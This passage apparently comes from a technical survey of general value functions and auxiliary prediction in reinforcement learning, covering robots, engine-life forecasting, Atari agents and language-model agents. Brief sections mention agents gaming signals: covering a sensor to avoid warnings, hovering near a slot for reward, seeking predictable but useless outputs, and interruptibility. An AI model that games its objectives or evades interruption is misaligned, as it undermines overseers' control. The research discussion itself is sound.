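Sutton and colleagues had tested off-policy learning on the same robot with their Horde architecture. In the time-to-obstacle experiment, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, and learned to predict how long it would take to reach the wall if it only drove forward. The predictions closely matched the observed times at three distances. To test predictions of stopping time, the experimenters repeatedly spun the robot up to speed and then halted it, first on carpet, then suspended in the air, then on a wooden floor. The prediction adjusted to each change.

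Another experiment trained eight control demons, each of which learned a policy for maximising one signal. Their signals included wheel speed, a magnetic sensor and the infrared beacon of the charging station. The robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random while the demons learned. After 100,000 steps, a little under three hours, all eight had learned policies that were close to optimal. Training a single demon that controlled the robot took about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long.

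To measure the policies, the experimenters switched learning off and let one demon at a time control the robot. The wheel-speed demon made the robot spin continuously. One of the proximity demons made it turn until its tail sensor gave the highest reading, then stop. In a separate experiment, the robot wandered randomly for 8.5 hours while a demon learned from this behaviour how to seek light. When that demon took control, the robot typically turned round and drove straight to the lamp, without further training.

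Each Horde experiment needed its own features and settings, which would be impractical for thousands of questions. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, used the same features and learning parameters for every prediction. They first had the robot learn 795 predictions while it moved at random, covering 53 sensors at three time scales for each of five policies that repeat a single action. Each step updated only the 159 predictions about the action just taken. The average error fell, and no prediction diverged. Earlier runs with larger step sizes had diverged despite GTD(λ)'s convergence guarantee.

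They then gave each of 1,000 predictions its own randomly generated target policy. A desktop computer updated them all in 85 milliseconds per cycle, and an internal measure of error fell over seven hours. This is weaker evidence than the first test provided, because the robot never followed any of the thousand policies to see whether the predictions came true. Accurately checking the longest predictions would have taken more than 30 seconds each, so one such check per policy would have taken over eight hours.

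Computing power was the main constraint in these experiments, and faster machines have relaxed it, but the amount of experience an agent needs can still be a problem. Modayil and Abbas (2023), in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, tested an agent that creates its own GVF questions as it learns. The experience it needed grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, on artificial problems whose number of states grew exponentially with the number of inputs. These problems were built to contain the kind of regularities the agent looks for, so other problems may be harder.

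### Predicting when a machine will fail

Recent work often uses GVFs for more specialised purposes than predicting all of a robot's sensors. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) uses them as extra learning tasks for a trading agent. Yan and colleagues use them to forecast how long equipment will last, and their results show where TD learning has a practical advantage over the more usual approach.

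The usual way to predict a machine's remaining life is to train a model on machines that have already failed, using the time left before failure as the target at each moment. This requires the full record up to the failure, but maintenance records are often incomplete. TD learning can use a fragment that ends before the failure because it needs only two successive states. The remaining life predicted now should equal one cycle plus the remaining life predicted a cycle later. No importance ratio is needed because the problem involves no actions.

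Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same neural network on C-MAPSS, a NASA collection of simulated jet-engine records. They trained on complete records and then on anonymous fragments, which kept the time to failure only if they included the failure. The table gives the average error in predicted remaining life as a fraction of an engine's lifetime.

| Engines | TD, complete records | Usual approach, complete records | TD, 10% of fragments | Usual approach, 10% of fragments |
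|---|---|---|---|---|
| one operating condition, one fault type | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
| six conditions, one fault type | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.633 |
| one condition, two fault types | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.653 |
| six conditions, two fault types | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.244 | 0.618 |

With complete records, TD learning did somewhat better than the usual approach, though the difference was small for two of the four groups. With fragments, TD learning's errors hardly grew, while those of the usual approach rose by about half in the first group and more than doubled in the others. The two approaches predicted the type of fault equally well when they had complete records.

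The network learns remaining life with a discount of 0.995, so its raw output understates long lifetimes, just as a discounted count of 20 steps to a wall came out as 8.8. Yan and colleagues convert the output back into cycles with

$$\hat r=\frac{\log\big(1-(1-\gamma)\,\hat v\big)}{\log\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this turns 8.8 back into 20. The conversion is exact only if the time of failure is certain.

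The results are probably a little optimistic. Yan and colleagues chose settings by their error on the test engines, although they did so for both approaches. The engines are also simulated, and the fragments were a random sample. In a real fleet, the missing records may belong to machines that differ from the rest, for example because someone repaired them early.

### How to judge a prediction

The most direct way for the robot to test a prediction is to record it, follow the target policy, add up the discounted cumulant and compare the total with the prediction. With a discount of 0.9, it can stop after 50 steps, because all later steps together carry only about half a per cent of the total weight.

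A perfect prediction still differs from most individual returns, because it is their average. The correct bump prediction for "always fast" is 5, but single returns typically differ from it by about 1.1. White and colleagues therefore divide the mean squared error by the variance of the returns. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the prediction is no better than a constant. The cleaning robot's perfect prediction of 5 would score exactly 1, because the robot has only one state, so its prediction never changes. A score near 1 can mean bad learning, poor features or a random signal.

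To test an off-policy prediction directly, the robot has to interrupt its normal behaviour and follow the target policy. White and colleagues spent half of the robot's 7.3 hours on such excursions for just five policies. For the thousand policies, they used an internal measure instead, which roughly checks whether the TD errors average out to zero whenever a given feature is active. This measure takes very little computation, but it can only detect errors that the features could correct. With a single feature that is always 1, a prediction that never varies can get a perfect score. Their estimate of the measure also starts at zero, before any learning, so a low early value is little evidence that the predictions are accurate.

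None of these measures covers actions the robot never takes. If the cleaning robot only drives slowly or rams, its estimate for "always fast" stays at 4, and it never records an error. Rare actions cause a different problem. If the robot drives fast on one step in a hundred, the ratio is 100, and with a step size of 0.1 a single fast step moves the estimate from 4 to 10 or to 0, depending on whether there is a bump. The estimate then jumps between 0 and 10 and never settles. A much smaller step size would prevent this but make learning very slow. Before trusting the prediction, a designer should therefore check how often, and in which situations, the behaviour policy takes the target policy's actions.

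Gaps in coverage do more damage when the agent maximises the signal than when it only predicts it. *SMAC* (2026), a paper about agents that move from recorded data to live learning, points out that a policy can shift towards bad actions whose value the critic has misjudged. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value the critic has overestimated. If the agent only predicts the signal, the same error makes one forecast wrong but does not change the agent's behaviour.

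A prediction can also have a low error and be useless. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) trained two predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle, about 2.5 seconds ahead, from the same data but with different features. One rose before the elbow moved. The other followed the current angle and had the lower error, but the first would be more useful for preparing the arm for a movement.

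The same problem can spread when one prediction is the cumulant for another. In a 2023 article in *Adaptive Behavior*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski placed an agent in a walled pen in the video game Minecraft. The agent learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out, then used that prediction to learn to predict whether there was a wall to its left or right. One version of the touch prediction used pixels from the agent's view. The other used a single constant feature, so it could only rise after a touch and then fall. The second version looked better on an internal error measure much like White and colleagues', but the left and right predictions that relied on it were badly wrong. One of them still predicted a wall on the left as the agent turned away from it.

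Accuracy still matters. A perfect prediction would have beaten the lagging one in both experiments, and a constant feature can easily satisfy the measure used in Minecraft. The difficulty is in choosing between two imperfect predictions, which is nearly always the choice in practice. An average over all time steps gives little weight to the few moments before a collision, when the forecast matters most. If a designer knows which moments those are, measuring the error there separately would reveal a prediction that arrives late.

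Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner's weights and step sizes instead. They give each feature its own step size, which shrinks as the feature's weight settles, and look for features with large weights and small step sizes. In Minecraft, this distinguished the useful touch prediction from the useless one, which the error measure had failed to do. However, they already knew which prediction was useful, and they tested the method only in one simple pen. The method also shows only whether the features suit the prediction being learned, so it would rate a well-learned prediction highly even if it were irrelevant to the agent's decisions.

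## Choosing which signals to predict

A robot with 53 sensors, four time scales and five target policies could learn more than a thousand predictions, most of which would be of no use to it. A designer can look for better cumulants in several places.

Raw sensor readings are the easiest choice because the agent already receives them and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the task. But many of them are irrelevant, especially when they come from a camera. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains about 21,000 numbers, most of which may describe background such as a wall.

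The designer can instead pick signals that matter to people, such as bumps or the charge left in the battery. This gives fewer questions, and everyone can tell what they mean, but the designer has to know in advance what will be useful. Signals can also come from the agent's own neural network. If training on reward has produced a unit that responds to doorways, doorways probably matter for the task. But the unit's meaning can change as the network learns, and people may not be able to tell what it is. Finally, the training procedure can search for useful cumulants itself, which takes more computation and can produce questions that nobody understands.

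The best signals to predict depend on what the predictions are for. A forecast used to maintain a bearing has to be about the bearing, even if something else is easier to predict. Much of the research since 2016 has instead been on auxiliary prediction, in which the agent learns to predict a signal because this improves the network that also chooses its actions. The agent may never use the predictions themselves.

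### How an unused prediction can change a policy

The robots that learned thousands of predictions had fixed features, so adding a prediction left their driving unchanged. A deep reinforcement learning agent learns its features too. The early layers of its network turn the input into features, and several output layers, called heads, read them. One head gives the action probabilities and others give the auxiliary predictions. Training reduces a combined loss:

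$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term comes from the reward, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, comes from the prediction errors. Each head learns only from its own errors, but the shared layers learn from both terms.

Suppose the cleaning robot's network has one feature, which is $u$ when the sofa is near and 0 otherwise. Near the sofa, the robot predicts $w u$ bumps and gives driving slowly a score of $p u$. Initially $u=0.5$, $w=2$ and $p=1$, so it predicts 1 bump. If the learning target is 2, the error is 1, and with a step size of 0.1 the update raises $u$ by $0.1\times1\times2=0.2$. This raises the score for driving slowly from 0.5 to 0.7. If the only alternative is driving fast, with a score of 0, a standard policy head then raises the probability of driving slowly from 62 to 67 per cent.

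The robot's driving has changed even though bumps are not part of its reward. If $p$ had been −1, the same update would have made slow driving less likely. The prediction error strengthened the feature, but $p$, which only the reward trains, determined how the feature affected the robot's driving.

Auxiliary predictions help most when rewards are rare, because they provide errors to learn from at every step. A feature that detects furniture helps a robot predict bumps, and probably also helps it clean around the furniture. A badly chosen prediction can do harm by taking up some of the shared layers' limited capacity.

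### UNREAL and its unused policies

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) made this approach popular with an agent called UNREAL. UNREAL added three auxiliary tasks to an actor–critic agent that played video games from the screen image.

The best known example is pixel control, which is used in UNREAL. It divides the central part of the image into a 20 by 20 grid, and the cumulant for each cell is how much its pixels have changed since the previous frame. Q-learning uses stored experience to learn which actions would change each cell's pixels most. UNREAL thus learns 400 policies, each maximising change in one cell, but pixel change is not its goal because the agents "do not make any direct use" of these policies (Jaderberg et al.).

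In the second task, the agent sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare, so the agent samples its training examples so that half of them lead to a reward. This skewed sampling would distort a value function, but here it only affects the features. The third task gives the ordinary value function extra training on stored experience.

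On 13 levels of the three-dimensional game Labyrinth, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for the same agent without auxiliary tasks. It matched that agent's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. On 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880 per cent of the human score and its median was 250 per cent, so a few very high scores account for much of the mean. These results were records in 2016 and are now of historical interest.

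The choice of signal made a large difference. On three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than having no auxiliary task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect reconstruction made the network concentrate on scenery, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

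They also argue that an agent learns more about the effects of its actions by learning to increase a signal than by predicting it. The maze comparison is only weak evidence for this, because pixel control used a horizon of many steps while the prediction task used a horizon of one. The longer horizon could explain the difference.

Learning to maximise a signal also carries a risk. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a thesis, suggests, but does not show, that giving pixel control too much weight could bias the shared features towards whatever changes the image most, and so lead the agent to seek out random, flickering scenes. Unlike a curiosity reward, pixel control never rewards the agent for reaching such scenes.

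### Letting reward choose the questions

Veeriah and colleagues used a second network, the question network, to generate the prediction tasks instead of designing them by hand. It takes the next few observations as input and outputs a set of cumulants and, in the Atari experiments, their discounts. It can use future observations because the agent needs it only during training. The main network contains the policy and learns to predict the discounted sums of these cumulants under that policy.

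Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the main network's parameters $\theta$ go through several updates, each of which reduces both the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the error in the predictions:

$$\theta_k=\theta_{k-1}-\alpha'\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta_{k-1})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\theta_{k-1},\eta)\big]$$

The question network's parameters $\eta$ stay fixed meanwhile. The outer loop then changes them once:

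$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\alpha\,\nabla_\eta\sum_{k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta_k)$$

The sum contains only the loss on the main task, so the questions affect it indirectly, by changing what the main network learns in the inner loop. The gradient that traces this effect back through the updates is called a meta-gradient. For example, suppose a cumulant is a weighted mixture of bumps and room temperature. If a little more weight on bumps would have given the robot features that helped it collect dust, the outer loop increases that weight.

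The effect takes several updates to appear, so in a small grid world, looking back over only one or two gave features too poor to learn anything useful. Looking back over 25 updates worked better than 50, perhaps because the gradient over 50 updates was noisier. Two questions were too few to learn a good policy, and 128 slowed learning.

In their most demanding test, Veeriah and colleagues trained the shared features only through the predictions, without using the reward loss directly. The agent still learned optimal policies in two small worlds. On the Atari games they tested, it roughly matched a strong agent that learned its features from reward, though it took longer. Under this restriction, random questions led to notably worse policies in the small worlds, and pixel control produced almost no learning on Atari.

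When both losses train the features, as is more usual, no auxiliary task beat the plain agent on all 57 Atari games. Discovered questions improved performance greatly on six of the ten games where pixel control had helped most, improved it slightly on two and reduced it on two.

The agent does not try to maximise a discovered cumulant. The outer loop changes which signal the agent predicts, and neither loop favours actions because they increase that signal. However, the outer loop selects cumulants based on reward, so a different reward would probably lead to different ones.

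Later work has made the questions easier to interpret. Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, first split the image into objects and then learned one cumulant for each of five parts. In one game, the predictions were highest near the objects they concerned. The agent had little or no advantage in a simple task with fixed objects, but it adapted faster than the agents it was compared with when the objects moved between episodes. When the predictions served as inputs to the policy, cumulants chosen by people still worked best. The method also tends to merge objects of the same colour. Michalski, Nath and colleagues, in *Task-Oriented Slot-Based Cumulant Discovery in General Value Functions*, later got similar performance without training the network to reconstruct objects, using the meta-gradient from reward alone.

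*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* applies the two-network method to trading shares. The plain agent uses PPO, a common actor–critic method, and its reward is the change in its account value after trading costs. The hand-designed task was to sort market conditions into clusters. The table shows annual returns in per cent from January 2024 to March 2025, a period not used in training.

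| Market | PPO alone | With the hand-designed task | With discovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (DJI) | 15.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| United Kingdom (FTSE) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| India (Sensex) | 11.9 | 13.6 | 16.7 |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 21.5 | 21.1 | 30.3 |

The hand-designed task helped in two markets and slightly hurt in the other two, while discovered questions helped in all four. All four indices rose over these fifteen months, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would trade in a long decline.

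### Turning features into subgoals

An agent may also benefit from pursuing a feature for a while. A robot that plans a long journey one motor command at a time has too many possibilities to consider. Planning is easier if the robot can treat "go to the doorway" as a single step. Such a step, called an option, consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. The designer or the agent still has to decide which options are worth learning.

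Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, create an option by setting the agent a smaller task based on one feature. The cumulant is the ordinary reward, and stopping in state $s$ adds a terminal value:

$$z_i(s)=\hat v(s)+(\bar w_i-w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of the state on the main task, $x_i(s)$ is the feature and $w_i$ is its current weight in that estimate. The bonus weight $\bar w_i$ is one of the highest values $w_i$ has had. The best policy for the option therefore collects reward on the way and stops where the feature is high. For the cleaning robot, being near the charger is worth a lot when the battery is empty but little when it is full. The bonus lets the robot learn how to reach the charger while its battery is still full.

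They illustrate this with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the far room gives a reward of 1, but each step in a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. An agent that learns only to reach the hallway quickly goes straight through the field. An agent that learns the reward-respecting version of this task goes around it, because stopping in the hallway is worth 1 and crossing even one square of the field would lose more reward than the agent could gain.

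Planning with the reward-respecting option found a good route much faster than planning with single moves. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with no option.

The agent pursues the feature as a goal while learning the option, and this affects what it does whenever it uses that option. But the planner does not use the bonus to choose between options. It compares them by the reward each is expected to bring and the main-task value of the state where each ends. If these predictions are accurate, the planner will not choose an option that gives up too much reward to reach its feature.

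Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Richard Sutton, puts this idea at the centre of a proposed design for general AI. The agent would continually construct features, turn the highly ranked ones into subtasks, learn an option for each, learn to predict what each option does, and plan with those predictions. While pursuing a subtask, the agent would still count any reward it lost along the way. OaK is a research outline, and many of its parts are still under development.

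### Predicting what a computer will print

Researchers have recently returned to auxiliary prediction for language-model agents. Such an agent might write a command, read the computer's output, and write another command. At the end, tests give a reward of 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise. Standard training applies only to the text the agent writes, so the agent does not learn to predict the computer's output, even though that output affects its later commands.

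*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added a loss for predicting that output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The prediction horizon is one step, which corresponds to a discount of 0. The loss adds little computation, because the model already processes the output as context, and it lets the agent learn from failed attempts, which were more than 85 per cent of all attempts in one setting. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and for online shopping (WebShop). The table gives success rates in per cent.

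| Test | Starting model | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 8 billion parameters | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 14 billion | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 8 billion, trained on expert examples | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.5 | 70.5 |

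These are small models, and the gain nearly vanished for the one that had already learned from expert examples. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Don't Mask the Environment*, where they added ECHO's loss to models that had already learned to imitate another agent's commands. The success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model barely changed. An 8-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 12.3 to 9.6 per cent, although it solved slightly more tasks when it had 16 attempts at each.

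Zhang and colleagues got better results by adding prediction earlier, while the model was still learning from examples. Before reinforcement learning, this made almost no difference to the smaller model, which solved 4.4 per cent of tasks with prediction and 4.5 per cent without. After identical reinforcement learning with no prediction loss, the version that had learned to predict solved 7.2 per cent and the other solved 5.6 per cent. With prediction, the larger model did slightly worse on single attempts but solved more tasks within 16 attempts. Learning to predict first and imitate afterwards brought no such benefit, so the model had to learn both together.

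Computer output also shows why raw observations can be poor targets, since it contains random identifiers and product names that no agent could predict. With the usual loss, a token to which the model gives a probability $p$ produces a gradient of size $1-p$ on its logit, so the least predictable tokens produce the largest gradients. Lu and colleagues use a loss whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$ instead. For a token with a probability of 1 per cent, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01.

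Other methods choose their targets more selectively. *Model What Matters* (2026) picks the parts of the output that are relevant to the agent's next response. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent first states what it is unsure about, and the training targets come from those statements. This consistently worked better than predicting the whole next observation. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) points out that what is relevant to the next response may not be relevant to eventual success. It uses a separate model to predict the outcomes of each candidate action, and values those outcomes by their effect on the task.

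### Telling influence from pursuit

An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what changes, can show whether predicting a signal affects behaviour, but the result depends on when the part is removed. Deleting UNREAL's auxiliary heads after training does not change how the agent plays, because the policy does not use their outputs. The agent does play worse if it is trained without the auxiliary losses, so the predictions affect its behaviour through the features that the heads share with the policy.

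Shrivastava and colleagues ran this second kind of ablation, with matched runs that differed only in the prediction loss. They also removed the reward instead, and in some settings an agent trained only to predict the computer's output got better at tasks it had not seen before.

The earlier test of reversing the signal's sign can help show whether the signal has become a goal, which an ablation cannot do. In the sofa example, if each bump counts as −1, the target becomes −2 and a robot with $w=-2$ predicts −1. The error is −1, and $u$ changes by $0.1\times(-1)\times(-2)=0.2$, the same as before. Since initial weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, the reversal makes no difference on average. The prediction affects how the robot drives, but learning it does not favour more bumps or fewer.

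Pixel control is harder to test this way. With the sign reversed, the auxiliary policies would learn to keep the image still. That may require different features, so the agent's behaviour could change even though it never follows those policies. A designer would have to check whether the original agent seeks out changing images more than an agent trained without pixel control does.

Text has no sign to reverse, but a designer can examine the loss. ECHO's prediction term takes each command as given and corrects the forecast of what follows, so it does not credit a command for producing predictable output. Yet when Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight on prediction from 0.05 to 0.2, some runs ended up issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. They attribute this to competition between the two objectives at high weights. Designers who use auxiliary prediction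 should therefore try several weights and check at each one whether the output is becoming more predictable while success on the task falls.

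## Acting on predictions without maximising them

UNREAL's auxiliary heads change its features, but the agent never uses their outputs. A forecast that the robot is about to hit the sofa is useful in practice only if it changes what happens. Always choosing the action with the fewest predicted bumps would do this, but it would also make avoiding bumps a goal. A designer can use the forecast in other ways, some of which come closer than others to making bump avoidance a goal.

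### Fixed responses

Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound came before food, and began to salivate when they heard it. Nobody rewarded them for salivating; they learned the prediction, and the response was already built in. Psychologists contrast this with instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns which actions lead to which outcomes. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines the two, using Pavlovian learning for fast reflexes and instrumental learning for flexible choices.

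Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, describe the machine version, called Pavlovian control. The designer chooses a threshold $\tau$ and two actions:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_1 & \text{if } \hat v(S_t)>\tau\\ a_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Learning changes the timing of the response but not the response itself. The best threshold for triggering it depends on how far ahead the prediction extends, how accurate the prediction is and how long the response takes to work.

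Pavlovian control does not maximise anything, because training does not reinforce the response based on its results. If a designer mistakenly programmed the cleaning robot to speed up whenever it predicted a bump, it would keep speeding up into the sofa, however many bumps followed.

In *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb*, Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2019) used a vibration as the response to a prediction. Five people without amputations, blindfolded and listening to music, moved a robot arm from side to side in a box. The system predicted the electrical load on the arm's shoulder motor over roughly the next 0.6 seconds, and a sleeve vibrated when the prediction passed a threshold. The average load was lower with this predictive feedback than when the sleeve vibrated only once the load was already high (p = 0.038). That later vibration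 was not significantly better than no feedback. All five people did the predictive task last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The response can also control a limb directly. In *Pavlovian Control of Intraspinal Microstimulation to Produce Over-Ground Walking*, Dalrymple, Roszko and colleagues imitated an injury to one side of the spinal cord in eight anaesthetised cats. A person moved one hind leg by hand while electrical stimulation of the spinal cord moved the other. The experimenters had to retune the stimulator for each of the four people who moved the first leg when it used thresholds on raw sensor readings, but not when it used thresholds on learned predictions. Within four steps, the predictions were good enough to trigger the stimulated leg's movements.

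A fixed response can work without a threshold, for example by ranking options by their predictions. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues predicted which of a robot arm's four joints its user would move next. Users of such arms often have to step through the joints in a fixed order to reach the one they want. Offering the joints in order of predicted use would have cut switching time to 8.49 minutes, from 9.98 with the best fixed order. These times are projections from recorded data, and nobody used the arm with the new order.

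### When the response removes its own evidence

Parker and colleagues stopped the learning before they tested the vibration, because a successful warning can erase the prediction behind it.

Suppose the cleaning robot drives slowly when it predicts more than 3 bumps and fast otherwise, and that it predicts bumps under its own current behaviour, with a step size of 0.1. When the prediction is 5, the robot slows down and stops bumping into things, and each slow step lowers the prediction by one per cent. After 51 steps the prediction is below 3 and the robot speeds up again. In the long run the robot drives fast about 60 per cent of the time and the prediction hovers around 3, so the level the designer meant as an alarm becomes the robot's average bump return.

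Off-policy learning can fix this. If the robot predicts bumps under "always fast", slow steps have an importance ratio of 0, so they leave the estimate at 5. The robot then never speeds up, but its estimate will also stay at 5 if someone clears away the furniture.

Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023), in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, tested this remedy on a robotic arm that moved between two walls. The arm backed off and reversed when it touched a wall or when the system predicted a touch. With on-policy TD learning, the prediction faded over repeated movements until the arm touched the wall again. The off-policy method, GTD(λ), learned a separate prediction for each direction. It made more contacts than the better of the two on-policy versions, although it was expected to solve the problem.

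Parker and colleagues attribute this partly to each prediction receiving fewer updates. The coarse description of the arm's position probably contributed too. The arm can take several steps within one position interval without touching anything. Each step lowers the prediction for continuing in that direction, even though the arm turns back before it could reach the wall.

Looking up the prediction for a position further ahead worked better, because the arm did not visit that position and so did not unlearn the prediction there. With a look-ahead of two intervals, the automated arm touched each wall once and then avoided both for the rest of the 50 back-and-forth movements. Looking ahead worked less well for the one human participant, who still hit a wall once with a look-ahead of four. The warning sound started late and people take time to react, so a look-ahead that suited the machine was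 too short for a person.

### Slowing a car

Graves, Rezaee and Scheideman (2020), in *Perception as prediction using general value functions in autonomous driving applications*, used a fixed response to control a car's speed. The cumulant is 1 when the zone in front of the car is clear and 0 when another vehicle is in it. They set the zone's length to 4 metres plus the distance the car travels in three seconds, which is about 87 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. They scale the cumulant by $1-\gamma$, so the predicted safety $\hat v$ lies between 0 and 1.

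The target policy is roughly "keep doing what I'm doing", with a little random variation. If predicted safety falls below a threshold, the controller changes its previous throttle or brake setting $a_{t-1}$ to

$$a_t=a_{t-1}-k\,(1-\hat v)$$

where $k$ is a constant. If 0.6 and 0.2 are both below the threshold, the car therefore slows twice as hard at 0.2 as at 0.6. When the prediction is above the threshold, the controller steers the speed towards a target.

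In a racing simulator, a car with a target speed of 100 kilometres per hour had to stop behind a stationary vehicle and behind one that braked suddenly from 80. The prediction-based controllers performed about as well as an established cruise controller and mostly kept their safety distance. Graves and colleagues had tuned them to match that controller, so the results are evidence that the method is workable but don't show that it is better. A small wheeled robot, the Jackal, then followed a walking person, approached an obstacle and met someone who stepped in front of it. It stopped without a collision every time.

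The speed control reacted more slowly on a full-sized car than in simulation, and the researchers had to add a term to the rule to stabilise it. Better predictions would not have fixed this, because the response to them was not learned.

A second controller, also tried in the simulator, compared 21 predictions of safety for different actions and favoured actions that were safe, close to the target speed and comfortable. It therefore pursues predicted safety, whereas the first controller only slows down when the prediction is low. The first controller would not change lanes or cover the sensor to raise the prediction.

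A fixed response does not by itself give an agent a reason to influence the signal or its sensor, but the rest of the agent may acquire one. Suppose a dust maximiser controls the cleaning robot except when a bump warning forces it to drive slowly. The robot collects less dust when it drives slowly, so the maximiser may learn to avoid warnings by driving around the sofa or covering the sensor. Whether it does depends partly on the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that Q-learning can ignore such interruptions because it values each action as if the agent could freely choose the next one, while Sarsa needs a modification to ignore them.

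### Predictions as inputs to a policy

If the agent's response to a prediction is fixed, the designer has to know what that response should be. The agent can learn how to respond instead if the predictions are inputs to a policy that maximises reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot moves between its original room and the crowded one, where driving fast causes 1.2 bumps per step. Its prediction for "always fast" is 5 in the original room and 12 in the crowded one, so it can use the prediction to tell which room it is in. If each bump spills one unit of dust, driving fast collects 1.5 units per step in the original room and 0.8 in the crowded one, while driving slowly collects 1 in both. A robot trained to maximise the dust it collects learns to drive fast when the prediction is 5 and slowly when it is 12. If each bump instead shook loose an extra unit of dust, the robot would learn to drive fast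 in both rooms.

The robot maximises the dust it collects and uses the bump prediction only as an input to its policy. Reversing the prediction's sign would make no difference once the policy had retrained, because the policy could learn the opposite weight for that input. The robot may still learn to seek or avoid bumps, but only if that helps it collect more dust.

Predictions of the agent's own future can give too little information to a policy that acts on them. Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, use the example of a car that should stay in the middle of its lane. If the car drives perfectly, the correct prediction of its future distance from the middle is always zero, on both straight roads and bends. They therefore predict what would happen if the car roughly repeated its last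 action. On a bend, that prediction shows how far the car would drift, and so how much it has to steer.

The car received predictions of its lane position and its angle to the road over several time scales, together with its speed and last action. Using several time scales made the driving much smoother and improved performance. These advantages extended to roads the car had not trained on, including roads with damaged lane markings in tests on the real robot. However, the learned drivers compared in the simulator completed only three of the six unfamiliar tracks.

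When a policy acts on predictions, the same prediction can come to mean something different if the predictor keeps learning or meets situations it has no experience of. The policy then responds to that prediction as it did before until it has had time to adapt.

The reward also needs checking, because a prediction can enter a design in two places. In *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, a robot arm learned to put a peg into a slot. Its policy received 24 predictions of the arm's position relative to the slot, along with seven force readings. Until the peg was in, however, the robot's reward at each step was

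$$\alpha_t=e^{-k\lVert\psi_t\rVert}$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of predictions and $k$ is a constant. The reward is largest when all the predictions are zero, so the robot was training to make them small. They were therefore part of its goal, which they would not have been as inputs alone.

After 6.8 hours of online training, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of its most recent attempts. In simulation, training with the extra reward worked far better than training with a reward for success or failure alone. But the robot can earn a reward of up to 1 per step by hovering next to the slot without inserting the peg, so a designer who uses such a reward has to make sure that finishing the task earns more.

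### Ceilings

A designer may not care exactly how many bumps there are as long as there aren't too many. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the return of the reward while keeping the expected return of a cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k C_{t+k+1}\Big]\le d$$

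Suppose the cleaning robot maximises dust with its bump return capped at 2. Always driving slowly gives a dust return of 10 and no bumps, while always driving fast gives a dust return of 20 and 5 bumps. If the robot drives fast with probability $p$ at each step and slowly otherwise, it gets $10+10p$ dust and $5p$ bumps. The largest $p$ the cap allows is 0.4, which gives 14 dust and 2 bumps, compared with 10 dust for driving slowly, the best single action within the cap. A constrained maximiser may therefore need to randomise, which an ordinary reward maximiser never needs to do in a fully observed environment.

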